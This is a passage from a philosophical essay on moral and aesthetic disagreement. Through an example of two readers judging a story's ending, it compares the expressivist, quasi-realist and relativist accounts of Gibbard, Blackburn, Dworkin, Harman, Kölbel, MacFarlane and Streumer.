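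This explains how they disagree, but not why either would call the other mistaken. Someone who wants to see a comedy doesn't think her friend's wish to see a thriller is false. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have argued that subjectivists can also appeal to clashes of attitude. But Mark Schroeder, whom Suikkanen cites, replies that this leaves a harder problem, because we can disagree with a moral claim by saying "That's false." If Ben's verdict reports his own disapproval, it is true however strongly Ana approves, so she can't call it false. Non-factualists avoid this result only if they can explain what Ana is doing when she calls it false.

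### Gibbard: norms for accepting norms

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the American philosopher Allan Gibbard explained normative judgements by the acceptance of norms, which are rules that forbid, permit or require things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his first approximation was that to call an action rational is to express one's acceptance of a system of norms that allows it. On his account, moral judgements follow from judgements about which feelings are rational, so an action is blameworthy if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. This account suggests that Ana, in the story, calls the ending good because she accepts norms on which it makes sense to admire it.

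Gibbard also gave such judgements a logic. He represented each judgement by the combinations of facts and norms that it rules out. Suppose that only two facts and two norms are in play:

| | Norm: condemn an ending that skips the hardest scene | Norm: condemn it only if the writer lost her nerve |
|---|---|---|
| The writer lost her nerve | Bad | Bad |
| The writer skipped the scene by design | Bad | Not bad |

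Ben's verdict that the ending is bad rules out only the bottom right-hand cell. Ana's verdict that it isn't bad rules out the other three, so in this small example she is committed to one fact and one norm. No combination is compatible with both verdicts, so they are inconsistent. This gives a clash of attitudes much the same structure as a clash of beliefs. It also allows Ana and Ben to disagree about the ending while agreeing about either the norms or the writer's nerve.

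Some of Gibbard's norms govern the acceptance of other norms. Ana may accept, for instance, that nobody should adopt a rule about endings to please a teacher or after reading only one kind of story. She can then judge how Ben came to accept his rule about skipped scenes as well as the rule itself. If he reached it through wide reading and honest reflection, she can approve of how he formed his verdict and still reject the verdict. Gibbard can thus keep the ordinary distinction between a reasonable judgement and a correct one, because each assessment expresses Ana's acceptance of a different norm.

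### How "correct" becomes a way of siding with Ben

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn also tried to show, in his quasi-realism, that people who think moral judgements express attitudes may still talk of moral truth. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, contrasts this with older expressivism such as Ayer's, which rejects the sentence "It is true that eating people is wrong". Blackburn wants to justify saying it, and saying that the wrongness of an act doesn't depend on our attitudes.

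He reads that last claim as a moral one, though it sounds like a denial of his own theory. Saying that cruelty is wrong only if I disapprove of it would express tolerance of cruelty in situations where I had come to enjoy it. I disapprove of cruelty in those situations too, so I say that its wrongness doesn't depend on me. Likewise, Ana can insist that the ending would have been just as good if she had read it in a bad mood.

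Deflationism makes the rest fairly easy. If "it is true that p" says no more than "p", then:

1. When Ben says "The ending is bad", he expresses his disapproval of the ending.
2. "It is true that the ending is bad" says no more than that, so it expresses the same disapproval.
3. To call Ben's verdict correct is to say that he has got things right, and what he judged is that the ending is bad.
4. So anyone who knows what Ben judged and calls his verdict correct also expresses disapproval of the ending.

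To call Ben's verdict correct or mistaken is therefore to side with him or oppose him. If Ana calls his verdict correct while judging the ending good, she is both for and against the ending. The argument that she can't do this works as well with attitudes as with facts about endings. A third reader who is undecided about the ending can't call either verdict correct without taking a side herself.

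Adding "really" doesn't help. Blackburn himself said of such additions, "We can add flowers without end." Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, explains that someone who calls an act really wrong may mean that it is dreadful, that the case is clear, or that it would be wrong whatever anyone thought. Each is a further moral judgement.

Ayer's account left Ana unable to say that Ben was wrong. Blackburn's allows her to say it, and if she is asked about Ben's verdict, consistency requires her to.

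### Plans that made sense and were still mistaken

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard rebuilt his theory around plans. On this account, to judge that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it, and one can plan for situations one will never be in, including being somebody else. Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (2014) defends Gibbard's claim that the account allows for innocent mistakes, in which someone's plan made sense but was wrong.

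In Kurth's main example, I consider where to go on holiday if I were you, and choose the mountains. Then I ask how to decide if I had lost confidence in my own judgement. You would trust an idealised version of yourself, and that adviser would choose the shore. So I can say that your plan to go to the shore made sense, because you took it from someone you trust, but was also a mistake, because you trusted a bad adviser.

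Steve Daskal had objected in 2009 that nobody could reasonably plan in this way. Any reason to trust an adviser about how to decide should also be a reason to trust them about where to go. A plan is also a commitment, so I would be committed to both the mountains and the shore. Kurth agrees about cases where I really doubt my judgement, but argues that if I am confident, I choose the shore only on the supposition that I am not confident. That plan is conditional, like a plan to go to Las Vegas if I win the lottery, and it doesn't conflict with my plan to go to the mountains. My direct answer stands because I don't have the doubts I was imagining.

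Ana can treat Ben's verdict in the same way. Perhaps a teacher he had good reason to trust taught him to distrust any ending that skips its hardest scene. Ana can grant that if she were in his place and unsure of her own judgement, it would make sense to follow the teacher. But when she judges the ending directly, she still thinks it is good, so she thinks the teacher led Ben into a mistake.

This separates correctness from warrant, which concerns how well someone reached a verdict, but not from Ana's own verdict, since she calls Ben mistaken only because her answer about the ending differs from his. If she came to doubt that answer and trusted the teacher instead, Kurth's own reasoning implies that she would have to follow the teacher's advice about the ending too. She would then think Ben correct, but would no longer disagree with him.

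Daskal's second objection concerns a psychopath called Mortis, who prefers to murder and trusts only an idealised version of himself who also prefers to murder. Daskal argues that when we plan for being Mortis, we have to plan to murder, and the only adviser available also recommends murder. So Gibbard can't say that Mortis is mistaken.

Kurth replies that we can assess planners as well as plans. Gibbard thinks that a trustworthy judge must be calm and well informed. A perfectly coherent Caligula could meet those conditions, so Gibbard adds that the judge must also have a normal mental constitution. Mortis doesn't have one, so we can give his judgements no weight, which Gibbard calls taking a parochial stance. We can say among ourselves that Mortis is mistaken, although Kurth thinks that saying it to Mortis would be browbeating.

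Kurth concedes too much in this reply. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis, but then says Mortis is wrong about what to do. It would be simpler to deny that we must plan to murder if we imagine being him, since we can plan for having his desires without endorsing them. Kurth mentions this option in a note but is unsure about it. The appeal to normality is also awkward, because he leaves open what to say if the Caligulas outnumber everyone else, and because an unusual response to art is sometimes the better one.

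Gibbard admits that every account of the right mental constitution settles "by fiat basic controversies over how to plan". He also accepts that talking about how to live has a point only where people's reactions are similar enough. Daskal might say that this isn't real objectivity. Kurth answers that Daskal would then be assuming the kind of objectivity that expressivists reject. That is a fair reply to someone who simply wants moral facts, but it is less convincing against Daskal's complaint that if Ben's verdict concerns what to think given Ben's constitution, it no longer conflicts with Ana's.

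### Is there anywhere outside to stand?

Non-factualists usually present their theory as neutral. Ayer said that a strictly philosophical book on ethics should contain no ethical pronouncements. J. L. Mackie made a similar separation in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). First-order questions are about what is right or wrong, and second-order questions are about what kind of thing such judgements are and whether anything makes them true. Mackie thought that people could be sceptical about second-order questions and still hold firm first-order opinions. He defended an error theory, on which ordinary moral judgements imply that some acts have a built-in demand to be done or avoided. Since he thought nothing could have that feature, he concluded that all such judgements are false.

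The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the separation in *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996). He argued that any claim about whether a moral view is correct is itself a moral claim. He called his opponents Archimedeans, after Archimedes, who is supposed to have said that he could move the Earth if he had somewhere else to stand.

Kramer quotes an example from one of Dworkin's later drafts. Affirmative action in university admissions may be morally wrong, morally required, or neither. An error theorist denies that it is wrong and denies that it is required, so he must think that universities are morally free to choose. But educators who hold that view defend it on moral grounds, against opponents on both sides. The error theorist has therefore taken a moral position too, although he claimed to have none.

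The same reasoning applies to the story. Suppose a philosopher says that neither "good" nor "bad" is a correct verdict on the ending. If "good" isn't correct, the ending isn't good, and Ana, who judged it good, must disagree. The philosopher has given a third verdict, that the ending is neither good nor bad, and can't claim to be neutral about Ana's.

Michael Smith replied that error theorists also deny that anything is morally permissible. Kramer thinks they have no reason to, because Mackie objected to built-in demands, and to call an act permissible is only to say that no such demand forbids it. Jonas Olson suggested that someone who calls an act "not wrong" merely hints that it is permissible, because people who say "not wrong" are normally speaking from within some moral code. An error theorist can cancel the hint by explaining that he isn't. Kramer gives the example of Jupiter's orbit,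 which is neither permissible nor forbidden because moral terms don't apply to it. He argues that an error theorist would need some reason to think that moral terms don't apply to human conduct either, and that Mackie's worry about demands doesn't supply one.

On that point Olson's position seems more defensible than Kramer allows. In a place without laws nothing is illegal, but it would be odd to say that the law there permits murder. Kramer's other argument is harder to answer. Whatever the error theorist says about permissibility, he has to accept that the Khmer Rouge did nothing wrong when they tortured and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone who thinks they did wrong must think him mistaken, so he is in a moral disagreement even if he never uses the word "permissible".

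Ayer seems better placed, because he calls moral judgements neither true nor false. Dworkin replied that to be a sceptic, someone like Ayer must deny something that moral believers say without denying any moral judgement. He thought nobody could do both. Smith answered that non-factualists now accept that moral judgements are true or false and express beliefs, and add only that these beliefs consist of desires or something like them. That is a claim about minds, and it is consistent with both "Lying is wrong" and its opposite, so Smith concluded that it isn't a moral claim. Kramer pointed out that this doesn't follow, because very abstract moral principles are also consistent with many opposed views about particular acts.

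Kramer nevertheless concedes that expressivism can be an account of what people do with moral talk, rather than of what moral sentences mean or whether they are true. He compares it with H. L. A. Hart's account of the rules by which societies identify, change and apply their laws. Hart concluded that no large society could last without such rules. This explains what the rules do without praising them, since a legal system can also support slavery. An expressivist can likewise explain how calling things right and wrong helps people to coordinate their lives without taking a side in any moral dispute.

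This seems right, and it partly answers Dworkin. A theorist can explain why Ben called the ending bad, and what he was doing when he said so, without having any opinion of the ending. But to say whether Ben was correct, the theorist would have to judge the ending.

If a quasi-realist such as Blackburn is entitled to say everything that a realist says, it is hard to see how they differ, and Kramer concludes that they don't. David Lewis argued in 2005 that quasi-realism is a kind of make-believe. Many readers took this for a blunder, because Blackburn plainly means it when he says that cruelty is wrong. Schwarz thinks that Lewis had other sentences in mind, such as the claim that we detect properties which inevitably make us favour or oppose things. A realist of the kind Lewis describes says this, and if the quasi-realist repeats it while believing it is false, he can only be pretending. Blackburn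 replied that he wanted to defend ordinary moral talk, not mistaken theories about it. "Ben's verdict is correct" is ordinary talk, so he can say it sincerely, and he still takes sides when he does.

### The charge of subjectivism

Jackson and Pettit argued in *A Problem for Expressivism* (1998) that expressivists are committed to the subjectivism that Ayer wanted to avoid. In their view, English speakers have in effect agreed to call an act wrong only when they disapprove of it. To keep to this agreement, a sincere speaker must believe that she disapproves. They infer that her sentence is true if that belief is true and false if it isn't, and therefore that the sentence reports her disapproval.

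If they are right, Ana can call Ben's verdict correct and keep her own, as she wanted. His "The ending is bad" would be true because he disapproves of the ending, and her opposing verdict would be true because she doesn't. But this is disappointing because, as Moore objected, Ana and Ben would no longer be contradicting each other.

Suikkanen sets out three replies. Michael Ridge found a hidden premise, that whatever I must believe to speak sincerely is what makes my statement true. But if I sincerely say that grass is green, I presumably believe that I believe it, yet the colour of grass is what makes my statement true. Smith and Daniel Stoljar argued that agreeing to use a sentence when we believe we are in a certain state needn't mean agreeing to report that state. James Dreier compared moral claims with commands. I can properly say "Open the door!" only if I am in a position to give orders,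 but nobody could infer from the command itself that I have commanded something. Similarly, "I have at least one moral attitude" doesn't follow logically from "Abortion is wrong".

Suikkanen finds these replies plausible, but he thinks that a weaker subjectivism follows anyway. His argument doesn't depend on what makes moral claims true, only on when it is correct to make them:

1. An act is wrong if and only if I can now correctly state that it is wrong.
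2. I can now correctly state that it is wrong if and only if I can now sincerely state it.
3. I can now sincerely state that it is wrong if and only if I now disapprove of it.
4. So an act is wrong if and only if I now disapprove of it.

(Ridge would put "believe that I disapprove" in the third line and change the conclusion to match.) The conclusion is hard to accept because it implies that the best evidence about whether an act is wrong is whether I disapprove of it, though it doesn't imply that my disapproval makes the act wrong.

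An expressivist will object to the second line. A racist may sincerely say that it is wrong to give minorities equal rights, but surely he doesn't say it correctly. Suikkanen asks what the expressivist means by this. If she means that the racist's statement fails to match the moral facts, she has given up expressivism. If she is expressing her own support for equal rights, Suikkanen can't see how her attitudes could set the standard for what the racist says. The immorality of the racist's statement isn't enough to make it incorrect either, since telling a murderer where one's friend is hiding would also be immoral, though the statement might be accurate.

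The expressivist has a better answer than Suikkanen allows. Ana's admiration for the ending explains why she calls Ben mistaken, but it isn't the standard she applies to him. If Ben asks why he is mistaken, she will say that the ending is good and talk about the last page. Just as anyone can hold a speaker to the rule "Say that grass is green only if it is green", she can hold Ben to the rule "Call an ending bad only if it is bad." A sincere speaker can be wrong by that rule, so the second line is false. "Correct" in the first line means getting things right, while sincerity shows only that someone is using words to express the attitude those words conventionally express.

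Suikkanen could fairly reply that Ben learns nothing from such a rule unless he already knows how to judge endings. He considers a more informative rule, on which a moral statement is correct if it fits the attitudes the speaker would have after making her present ones as coherent and well informed as possible. Blackburn used a similar idea to explain how he himself could be mistaken. But Suikkanen points out that someone who starts with cruel attitudes might improve them in this way and still approve of torture. And if Ana and Ben each made every such improvement and still disagreed, both verdicts would be correct under this rule.

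## Correctness relative to a judge, 1975–2025

Relationalists, who make correctness relative to a judge or a standard, accept that Ana's and Ben's verdicts are both correct, a result expressivists would rather avoid. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a view of this kind about some moral judgements in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He called it "a soberly logical thesis", as Lomasky notes in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, because it concerned the logical form of those judgements and not the variety of human customs.

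### Motion and morals

A passenger on a train says that her suitcase is still, and a man on the platform says that it is moving fast. Both are correct, because a thing moves only in relation to some background. Harman claims in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that an act is likewise right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, a set of demands that the people it applies to have strong reasons to follow.

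Most people who talk about motion have never thought about what it is relative to, but Harman finds it implausible that all their judgements about it are false. Whether or not they realise it, they respond to motion relative to something, usually the ground, and he counts a judgement as true if it gets that relative motion right. He treats moral judgements the same way. Even someone who believes in absolute right and wrong can make a true moral judgement, if it fits the framework she is actually responding to.

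Harman's view seems to conflict with the equivalence schema, on which it is true that p if and only if p. In his example, Jack has a vegetarian framework and says that eating meat is wrong, while Jill has a different framework and says that it isn't. Harman counts both remarks as true, so the schema seems to commit him to saying that eating meat is both wrong and not wrong. He replies that the schema doesn't apply to relative claims. If Jack says "I am sick", Harman doesn't judge whether the remark is true by whether he himself is sick.

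That is right about the sentence "I am sick", but Kölbel's proof of line 2 was about propositions. The schema works once we know what Jack said, which is that Jack is sick. So the comparison with "I" helps Harman only if Jack and Jill have said different things about eating meat.

James Dreier accepted this consequence in 1990, in a theory he called speaker relativism. It relies on David Kaplan's distinction between a word's character and its content. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking, and its content is the person it refers to, which changes with the speaker. Streumer (2025) explains in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that, on a view like Dreier's, "wrong" also has a single meaning for everybody but ascribes different properties depending on who uses it. Dreier described his theory as in a way the child of emotivism, but his speaker describes an act by her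 own standard rather than venting her disapproval of it, as Ayer's does.

### Three places to put the standard

Suppose the ending is good by Ana's standard, a, and bad by Ben's standard, b, and that neither has misread the story or misapplied a standard. Relationalists can agree on all this and still disagree about what role the standard plays.

On Dreier's approach the standard is part of what each person says, so I'll call this the built-in view. Ben judges that the ending is bad by his standard, b, and Ana judges that it is not bad by hers, a. Both speak truly, and they don't contradict each other. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, compares "wrong" in this sense with "tall". George can be tall for a man and not tall for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall apart from any comparison. On the built-in view Ana can easily call Ben's verdict correct,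 but only because she doesn't reject anything he affirmed.

On what I'll call the judge view, Ana and Ben consider the same content, that the ending is bad. This content includes no standard, and it is true by standard b and false by standard a. Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, argues that such contents are familiar. For example, the belief that it is Tuesday is correct only on Tuesdays. In another example, which he takes from David Lewis, a man named Heimson wrongly believes that he is David Hume, the same thing that Hume believed correctly.

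The judge view then says that a verdict is accurate if its content is true by the standard of the person who makes it. Ana can therefore say two things:

1. Ben's verdict is accurate, because the ending is bad by b.
2. What Ben judged is false, because the ending isn't bad.

When Ana says in the second line that it isn't bad, she speaks by her own standard, as people do when they don't mention a standard. The two remarks are consistent because one is about Ben's judging and the other is about what he judged. Kölbel also keeps the equivalence schema and gives up only the other principle in his proof, that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that isn't true. In the 2004 paper he replaced it with the principle that it is a mistake to believe what isn't true from one's own perspective. Ana can't tell the two principles apart when she applies them to her own current verdicts, which may be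 why line 2 looked like a platitude.

John MacFarlane, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), also holds that Ana and Ben are judging the same content, but he makes a verdict's accuracy depend on the standard of whoever is assessing it. I'll call this the assessor view. Ana must call Ben's verdict inaccurate by her standard, a, and Ben must call hers inaccurate by his, b.

| | What Ben judges | Ana on Ben's verdict | Ana on what he judged |
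|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in view | That the ending is bad by b | Accurate | True |
| Judge view | That the ending is bad | Accurate | False |
| Assessor view | That the ending is bad | Inaccurate | False |

Only the judge view gives the second strength of separability when Ana and Ben share a content. Ana can call Ben's particular verdict correct while rejecting the content he judged.

The judge and assessor views also differ about Ana's past verdicts. Suppose she called a sentimental novel good when she was twenty, but it is bad by her present standard. On the judge view, her old verdict was accurate and still is. On the assessor view, it was inaccurate and she should take it back. MacFarlane regards this as a point in favour of his view, because people tend to take back what they said about taste when their tastes change. Streumer thinks expressivists can explain this behaviour equally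 well.

### What is left of the disagreement

On the judge view, Ana and Ben take different attitudes to the same proposition. The usual definition counts this as disagreement, but that definition fails once a proposition can be true for one person and false for another.

Kölbel (2018), in *Perspectival representation and fallacies in metaethics*, gives a case that shows why. He believes that his neighbours have a cat, and you believe that your neighbours have a cat. On the framework he favours, these beliefs have the same content, whose correctness depends on who believes it and when. Now suppose instead that you know your neighbours have no cat. You reject the content that he accepts, but nobody would say that the two of you disagree. So a shared content isn't enough for Ana and Ben to disagree.

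Kölbel also admits that we could describe the facts differently. Gottlob Frege, whom he takes as the source of the classic approach, required that two beliefs with the same content always be correct or incorrect together. A follower of Frege would say that Kölbel's belief is about Kölbel's neighbours, that your belief is about your neighbours, and that the two beliefs are similar in some other way. Kölbel thinks the choice between the frameworks is not substantial as long as each can describe the similarities that the other picks out. If he is right, the built-in view and the judge view may differ largely in how they describe the same facts. Ana's remark that Ben's verdict is accurate and its content false would then mean little more than that the ending is bad by b and not by a.

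A defender of the judge view therefore has to find the disagreement somewhere else. One candidate is Stevenson's clash of attitudes, since Ana is for the ending and Ben is against it. But a defender of the built-in view can appeal to the same clash, so it is no reason to prefer a shared content.

Kölbel's own suggestion, made in 2020, draws on a common account of assertion. On that account, to assert something is to propose that everyone in the conversation accept it for the conversation's purposes. If Ana says that a painting is beautiful and nobody objects, the group will go on to treat it as beautiful, whereas if she says that it is her favourite, the group accepts only that it is her favourite. Ana and Ben are then competing over what they will both take for granted about the ending as they talk. This would explain why they bother to argue, and why the argument tends to stop when one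 of them says "Well, by my standards".

It is less clear why they should want a common answer. They might need one if they were judging a competition together. Kölbel thinks that in ordinary talk we expect agreement from people whose taste we presume to share. Harman said much the same about morals in 1978. He held that a relativist who calls an act wrong, without saying by which morality, presupposes that her listeners share her morality. If she finds out that they don't, she must stop saying it or misuse the language. So under Harman's rule, once Ana knew that Ben judged by b, she would have to withdraw the plain verdict when talking to him. She would be like the passenger or the man on the platform after they have heard about relative motion. The teaching notes *Lessons from Einstein on Ethics* (2005) point out that nobody would do research to find out which of those two is really correct.

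### Why Ana should care about accuracy

How useful it is for Ana to know that Ben's verdict is accurate depends on what his standard is. Kölbel calls a concept judge-dependent if it follows this schema:

It is correct for a person to apply the concept to an object if and only if that person is disposed to respond to it in a certain way under favourable conditions.

For "funny" the response is amusement, and for "beautiful" it is a kind of pleasure that Kölbel calls aesthetic delight. Favourable conditions require at least that the judge is awake, sober and paying attention. The schema gives no standard of its own to a judge that lacks such responses, as a machine may. Kölbel's evidence comes from how we assess competence with a concept. We would doubt that someone had grasped the concept of beauty if she regularly called things beautiful that gave her no such delight even in favourable conditions,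 but not if she merely had different taste from ours.

If "good ending" were treated in the same way, Ana could admit that she may be mistaken, because she may have read the story half asleep. She could also state the standard for any person without relying on any verdict, since a psychologist could in principle find out what delights whom. Together with what she already has on the judge view, this would give her all three strengths of separability.

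However, Ana now has a different reason to care whether Ben is correct. If he is right that a shop sells lightbulbs, she can go there and buy one. If his verdict on the ending is accurate, she learns how the ending affects him. That will help her choose his birthday present, but it gives her no reason to reconsider her own verdict unless she thinks their tastes are alike. Their dispute therefore fails Wright's test of a genuine disagreement, which requires her to have such a reason.

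She does have a reason to care about her own accuracy, since delight is worth having and accurate verdicts help her find it. Kölbel counts this as an advantage of his account, because it explains why people normally want to see or hear what they judge beautiful. But the explanation applies only to a person's own verdicts, and the second strength of separability concerns someone else's.

Matravers (2010), in *Aesthetic Relativism*, doubts that even the first-person case is about delight. He imagines someone who puzzles for years over whether Mark Rothko's paintings are great, visiting the collections in London, Houston and Washington and reading the biography. If she only wanted to know whether the paintings pleased her, she could answer quickly. Drawing on Malcolm Budd, Matravers thinks she is trying to understand the paintings well enough to tell whether they merit being found rewarding.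 He finds it "barely coherent" that they might merit this only for her.

Kölbel can explain the years of study by allowing that conditions for judging art may be favourable only to someone with experience and training, so the viewer may not yet know how she would respond. He can also say that, on the judge view, she ends up calling the paintings great without adding "for me". Matravers defines relativism as the view that "x is aesthetically valuable" means only that somebody finds x aesthetically valuable. This definition is closer to the built-in view than to the judge view.

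Even so, the viewer would have to accept that someone who understood Rothko equally well but responded differently could accurately deny that the paintings are great. If she thinks she has found good reasons in the paintings themselves, she will resist this and want to know what the other person makes of those reasons. Matravers says something similar about two readers who agree in their understanding of a novel by D. H. Lawrence but disagree about its value. They can go on to discuss whether their understanding supports one evaluation or the other, and they need not declare the disagreement blameless.

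### Faultless disagreement from the inside

In the 2004 paper, Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as one in which one person judges that p, another judges that not-p, and neither has made a mistake. If a mistake is judging something that isn't true by one's own standard, Ana and Ben's disagreement is faultless. It is harder to say whether Ana can think that neither of them is mistaken while she is still arguing with Ben.

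Harman stated the objection in 1978, although he was defending relativism. Calling a judgement right seems to mean endorsing it, so someone who says that two conflicting judgements are both right must agree with each and therefore disagree with himself. The speaker might instead say that both judgements are justified. That is harmless in a borderline case, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but relativists mean their claim to cover clear cases too. If the speaker says that each judgement is justified only for the person who makes it, the two people will then disagree about which judgement is justified.

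Ana can avoid endorsing Ben's verdict if she separates its accuracy from the truth of what he judged. But then she thinks his belief about the ending is false, and by Richard's reasoning about the two cheeses, this means she thinks he is mistaken.

Ana could answer Richard that a person can believe something she now calls false without having made a mistake. On Wednesday, for example, she calls it false that it is Tuesday, but she doesn't think Ben was mistaken to believe it the day before. This is a good answer, but she and Ben don't disagree about the date. The more verdicts on endings resemble beliefs about what day it is, the easier it is to call Ben faultless and the harder it is to say what he and Ana disagree about.

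She can coherently call Ben's verdict accurate and still disagree with him if their disagreement is only one of attitude, like that of the friends who want to see different films. But she wanted more than this at the start, when she thought she was right about the ending and not merely in favour of it.

Harman's own answer depended on who was judging. Before Einstein, physicists assumed that an object's mass was the same in every frame of reference. We still count one of their measurements as right if the corresponding relative claim is right for the frame in which the physicist was working. Harman thought that a relativist can similarly say that two absolutists' conflicting moral judgements are both right, each in relation to the morality of the person who made it.

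Harman denied that two relativists could both be right when their judgements really conflict. If they judge in relation to different moralities, their judgements don't really conflict. So Harman can call both sides of a dispute right when he is an onlooker and they don't know his theory. Ana would no longer be a party to the dispute once she learned the theory. His account therefore doesn't meet Wright's requirement of Parity, that the people in a dispute must be able to see it as faultless.

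Kölbel finds it coherent to grant that someone else follows all the rules for the concept of beauty in calling a thing beautiful, but to deny that it is beautiful because the same rules require the speaker to deny it. But he would find it very odd for Ana to say that Ben applies the concept "wrong" correctly to eating meat, but that eating meat isn't wrong.

This oddness leads him to two possible conclusions, neither of which he likes. Perhaps the rules for moral concepts require us to judge both by our own approval and by an ideal judge's. Those rules conflict whenever the two differ, so our moral concepts would be incoherent. Or perhaps the only rule is to follow one's own approval, and everyone who demands agreement about morals is confused about the concepts they use. A realist would add that the rule might have nothing to do with anyone's approval.

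All of this relies heavily on Kölbel's sense of what sounds odd. In *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, he admits that an investigator's own reflections may be biased and that collecting judgements from many people would be better. He also admits that his own judgements are easy to obtain.

### Experts who don't share a standard

Kölbel addresses the worry that consulting a critic is pointless if correct verdicts vary from judge to judge. He replies that we can admire a judge for several things.

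One measure of an expert on taste is how reliably her verdicts fit her own responses. That reliability makes her good at applying a concept such as "tasty", but her verdicts guide other people only if they share her taste. So nobody asks an expert whether vanilla ice cream is tastier than chocolate, because tastes differ too much on that question. Someone might ask her which of two vanilla ice creams is tastier, because people who like vanilla are more likely to agree.

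Another is how well she detects the features that cause people's responses. Hume's two kinsmen showed this ability when they tasted leather and iron in the wine. A wine expert may recognise a region or a production method, and an expert on painting may notice how the composition produces its effect. Ana can rely on Ben for such information even though he judges by b. If he tells her that the last page repeats the first almost word for word, she can reread it and see how the repetition affects her. Even an evaluative remark, such as that one painter's still lifes are better than another's, can alert a listener to a difference she hadn't noticed.

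People also treat someone as an expert because they admire her taste and would like to acquire it. Kölbel compares such experts to gurus. They are poor sources of testimony, since Ana can't decide to be delighted by what delights them. At best, she can keep looking at the right pictures and hope her responses change.

He illustrates the difference with a group whose members are supposed to delight in Florence, though many don't. An expert can tell them what a person with the approved taste would correctly say about the city. But a visitor who takes no delight in Florence but calls it beautiful because the expert does has judged incorrectly by Kölbel's schema. He calls such judgements inauthentic, and thinks they are close to insincerity without being lies. Hume, by contrast, would have told the visitor to suspect his own taste.

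Kölbel has a similar explanation for Hume's cases of absurd taste. If rotten eggs give Fungus the Bogeyman, a character in a children's book, the right sort of pleasure, he is correct to call them delicious. According to Kölbel, we think the verdict must be wrong because we condemn any taste that would make it correct. Hume excused differences in taste due to age and temperament only among good works, but Kölbel's schema has no such limit.

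On this account, critics can still do most of what they do, but the dispute moves from the verdict to the taste behind it. Ana can grant that Ben's verdict is accurate and still say that he has bad taste, and Ben will reply that his taste is better than hers. Kölbel suspects that verdicts on taste also depend on the judge. If they do, each of them is accurate about the other's taste, and calling a verdict accurate again doesn't resolve their disagreement. If they don't, there is a standard after all, and Ana will want to know why it doesn't apply directly to endings.

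### Relativists who borrow from quasi-realists

Harman raised the possibility of a relativist who introduces a non-relative way of talking so that he can assess Jack's and Jill's claims by his own framework. Streumer worked out roughly this kind of proposal for reductive realists. Reductive realists think that wrongness and other normative properties are descriptive properties, which words such as "disapproved of" or "causes suffering" could also pick out. Robust realists think that at least some normative properties are not descriptive.

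He starts with the version that looks most relativist, on which "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the user of the word. If Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, then his judgement that lying is wrong and her judgement that it isn't both seem to be true. Robust realists object that this clashes with three things that people ordinarily believe:

- It is possible to be mistaken about whether something is wrong.
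- When one person thinks that something is wrong and another thinks that it is right, at least one of them is mistaken.
- If something is wrong, it would still have been wrong if we hadn't thought so.

Quasi-realists can accept all three claims by reading them as expressions of further attitudes. The claim that one can be mistaken might express approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval in response to new information. The claim that one of two opponents must be mistaken might express disapproval of their responding in opposite ways to the same facts. As Blackburn says about cruelty, the claim that a thing would still have been wrong might express disapproval of doing it even in circumstances where we wouldn't disapprove.

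Streumer proposes that reductive realists can say that the same three claims ascribe properties that depend on these attitudes. On this reading, when Fred says that one can be mistaken about whether lying is wrong, he ascribes to lying the property that he approves of being willing to revise his disapproval of it. If he does approve of this, his claim is true. This reading is surprising, but Streumer points out that students find the quasi-realist reading just as surprising when they first meet it.

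He makes one more change, which matters most for Ana. He takes the "user" of the word "wrong" to be the person who assesses a judgement, not the person who makes it. When Fred assesses Susan's judgement, the word concerns what Fred disapproves of, so he counts her judgement false, just as she counts his false when she assesses it. Streumer defends this idea with the phrase "the property that the reader of this sentence is currently thinking about", which picks out different properties depending on who reads it.

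His proposal is a version of the assessor view. He lets the content of a judgement vary with the assessor, whereas MacFarlane keeps the content fixed and lets its truth vary. On either version Ana must call Ben's verdict false, so a relativist who answers the charge of relativism in this way can no longer tell her that it is correct.

Ana's case also raises a problem for the proposal. Suppose she doesn't mind if people respond differently to the same story. Then she lacks the attitude that would make it true for her to say that one of two people who disagree about the ending must be mistaken. So she should deny this claim. But she also counts Ben's verdict as false, and people who judge falsely are ordinarily mistaken. Streumer assumes that people have the attitude Ana lacks, which is plausible about lying but less so about fiction. Quasi-realists who read the claim as Streumer does have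 the same problem.

Streumer then asks how much still separates the reductive realist from the expressivist. He imagines two communities whose members have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and call the same judgements true. Expressivism is true of one community and his version of reductive realism is true of the other. In both, people say that lying is wrong because it undermines trust, not because they disapprove of it. Asking them how their words relate to their attitudes wouldn't reveal which community is which, since most wouldn't understand the question and the philosophers would be divided. He suggests that the difference may not matter philosophically, and that both theories are forms of what he calls perspectivalism.

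MacFarlane distinguishes two questions about Ana's and Ben's conflicting verdicts. The first is whether both are accurate when assessed from a single perspective. The second is whether each is accurate when assessed by the person who made it. Robust realists answer no to both. Relativists answer no to the first and yes to the second, and robust realists will say that expressivists who accept deflationism are committed to the same answers. Quasi-realist moves make this similarity hard to notice, because Ana can assess Ben's verdict only from her own perspective, and from there it is simply false.

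Streumer concludes that if these moves rescue expressivists from the charge of relativism, they rescue reductive realists too. He acknowledges that a robust realist may instead conclude that the moves must be faulty if they can rescue a theory that equates wrongness with the speaker's disapproval. This reply is strongest when applied to the claim that one can be mistaken. On the theory Streumer starts from, Fred can be wrong about lying only if he is wrong about what he disapproves of. It is hard to see how his approval of keeping an open mind could create another way for him to be wrong.

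Streumer's reductive realist could treat that complaint as she treated the three ordinary beliefs. If a critic says that the words don't ascribe the properties she says they do, she can take him to be ascribing a property that depends on his disapproval of reading the words that way. Someone who dealt with every complaint in this way would accept every claim that a robust realist accepts. Streumer thinks that anyone who tried to hold this view would end up believing robust realism instead.

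## Judges who use different value concepts, 1991–2020

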